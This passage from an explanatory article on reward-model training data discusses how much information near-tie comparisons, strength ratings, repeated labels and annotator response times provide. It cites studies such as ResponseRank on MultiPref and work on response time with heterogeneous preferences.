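When annotators simply choose the better response, a pair of equal quality gives 2.4 times as much information as a pair with a quality gap of 2, if the features differ by the same amount in both pairs. A tie button with a threshold of 1 reduces that advantage to 1.4 times, and the four-step rating almost removes it. If annotators could report the exact difference they sensed, as in the metric questions of conjoint surveys, the information would be 0.333 at every gap. For an annotator who overuses the tie button, near ties become the least informative questions, because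 "about equal" is the expected answer.

These figures assume that people rate as carefully as they choose and that the developer knows each person's thresholds, but neither is guaranteed. One annotator's "slightly" can be another's "much", and people may judge the strength of their own preferences poorly. Rating also requires a second judgment on every pair.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks each annotator's comparisons by strength separately, which avoids comparing one person's "slightly" with another's. It then trains the reward model to give stronger preferences larger reward gaps. This can reveal the order of two responses that nobody compared directly. If someone strongly prefers A to C but only slightly prefers A to B, then B is probably better than C.

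They tested the method on MultiPref, in which 227 crowdworkers marked each preference as slight or clear. Using those ratings raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 points over an ordinary reward model, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.414). Two levels of strength may be too coarse, and the method could learn only from rankings that contained both kinds of rating. The calculation shows that good strength ratings could replace much of what near ties offer, but real ratings added little in this test. Using agreement between annotators instead raised accuracy by 3.0 points and matched the ordinary model's final score with about 30% fewer pairs.

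### Repeated labels

Agreement can only be measured if several people label the same pair, and MultiPref has four labels per pair. A developer who already has these labels gets the 30% saving without any extra labeling. Someone starting from nothing would need 280 labels to get four for each of 70 pairs, and the experiment doesn't show whether 280 pairs with one label each would have done better.

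A developer who can collect five labels could get one for each of five different pairs or ask five people about one near tie. At a gap of 0.2, each label is right 55% of the time, and the majority of five is right only about 59% of the time. At a gap of 1, those figures rise to 73% and about 88%. Reaching 88% on the near tie would take around 130 labels.

Repetition therefore helps least on the pairs where a single label is least reliable. For estimating a reward model's weights, one label on each of five varied pairs is usually more useful than five labels on one pair, because the five pairs can cover five combinations of features. Fisher information adds up across labels, so five labels on one pair provide five times the information of one, but all of it concerns the same combination.

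Repeated labels are more useful for identifying close pairs. At a gap of 0.2, five annotators split three to two 61% of the time and all agree 7% of the time. At a gap of 2, they split three to two 11% of the time and all agree 53% of the time. A single label can't show whether a pair is close. Developers can keep this information by training on the share of votes instead of only the majority vote.

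The calculation for majority votes also assumes that everyone has the same chance of choosing each response. When tastes differ, as with the two necklace answers, a developer has to ask the same people again to find the two camps. If everyone saw an exact tie, about 10 of 20 people would repeat their first choice. If each person favoured one answer by a gap of 2, about 16 would. Everyone has to read the pair again, after a delay long enough to forget their first answer, so the test makes most sense for a small sample of disputed pairs.

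### Response time

Response time might indicate the strength of a preference without an extra question. Psychologists often explain choices with the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold for one option. Evidence builds up faster when the quality gap is larger, so clear choices tend to be quick. If nobody records response times, the model is equivalent to Bradley-Terry, because both give the same choice probabilities.

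With a fixed threshold, an exact tie takes about 1.3 times as long to decide as a gap of 2, and about twice as long as a gap of 4. But individual times vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 80% of the average at an exact tie, so one slow answer is weak evidence that the pair is close in quality.

Response times could still be useful in bulk. If the developer knows the threshold, recording them raises the information from a comparison from 0.105 to 0.190 at a gap of 2, and from 0.018 to 0.121 at a gap of 4, on the scale of the table above. The information from an exact tie stays at 0.250. The information per second of deciding is then the same at every gap, so they weaken the case for near ties, as strength ratings do.

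Response times can also correct a mistake that choices alone hide. Suppose 70 of 100 annotators prefer response A by a gap of 1 and the other 30 prefer B by a gap of 4. A gets 52% of the choices, although the average gap favours B by 0.5. The people who prefer B would typically answer in about half the time the others take. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proves that choices and times together can recover the average preference even when each anonymous person answers only once.

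They tested this on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. They first estimated each person's weights separately and averaged them, then tried to recover that average from a sample of anonymous answers. With 5,000 answers, the estimated weights had a cosine similarity to the average of about 0.998 with response times and 0.993–0.994 without them, where 1 means the directions match exactly. The improvement was consistent but small, since choices alone already came close. The method also assumes that everyone has the same decision threshold, so a cautious person who takes longer over every answer would appear to have weak preferences.

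Results are mixed when researchers use response times to train reward models. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) reports clear gains over training on choices alone on image-preference benchmarks. With simulated times, Kaufmann and colleagues needed only 61–83% of the data to match an ordinary model. But the real times in MultiPref did not help, even when the researchers compared each annotator's times only with that annotator's other times and grouped responses by length. MultiPref's annotators also had to rate the strength of their preferences, judge several qualities and justify their choices, which may have obscured how long they took to decide.

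Recording times takes no extra work from annotators, but reading time could hide the signal in the same way. Two long responses can take minutes to read, while two images take a moment to view, so a break or a skimmed paragraph could change the total by more than the quality gap does. Starting the clock after the annotator finishes reading might help, although people often make up their minds while they read.
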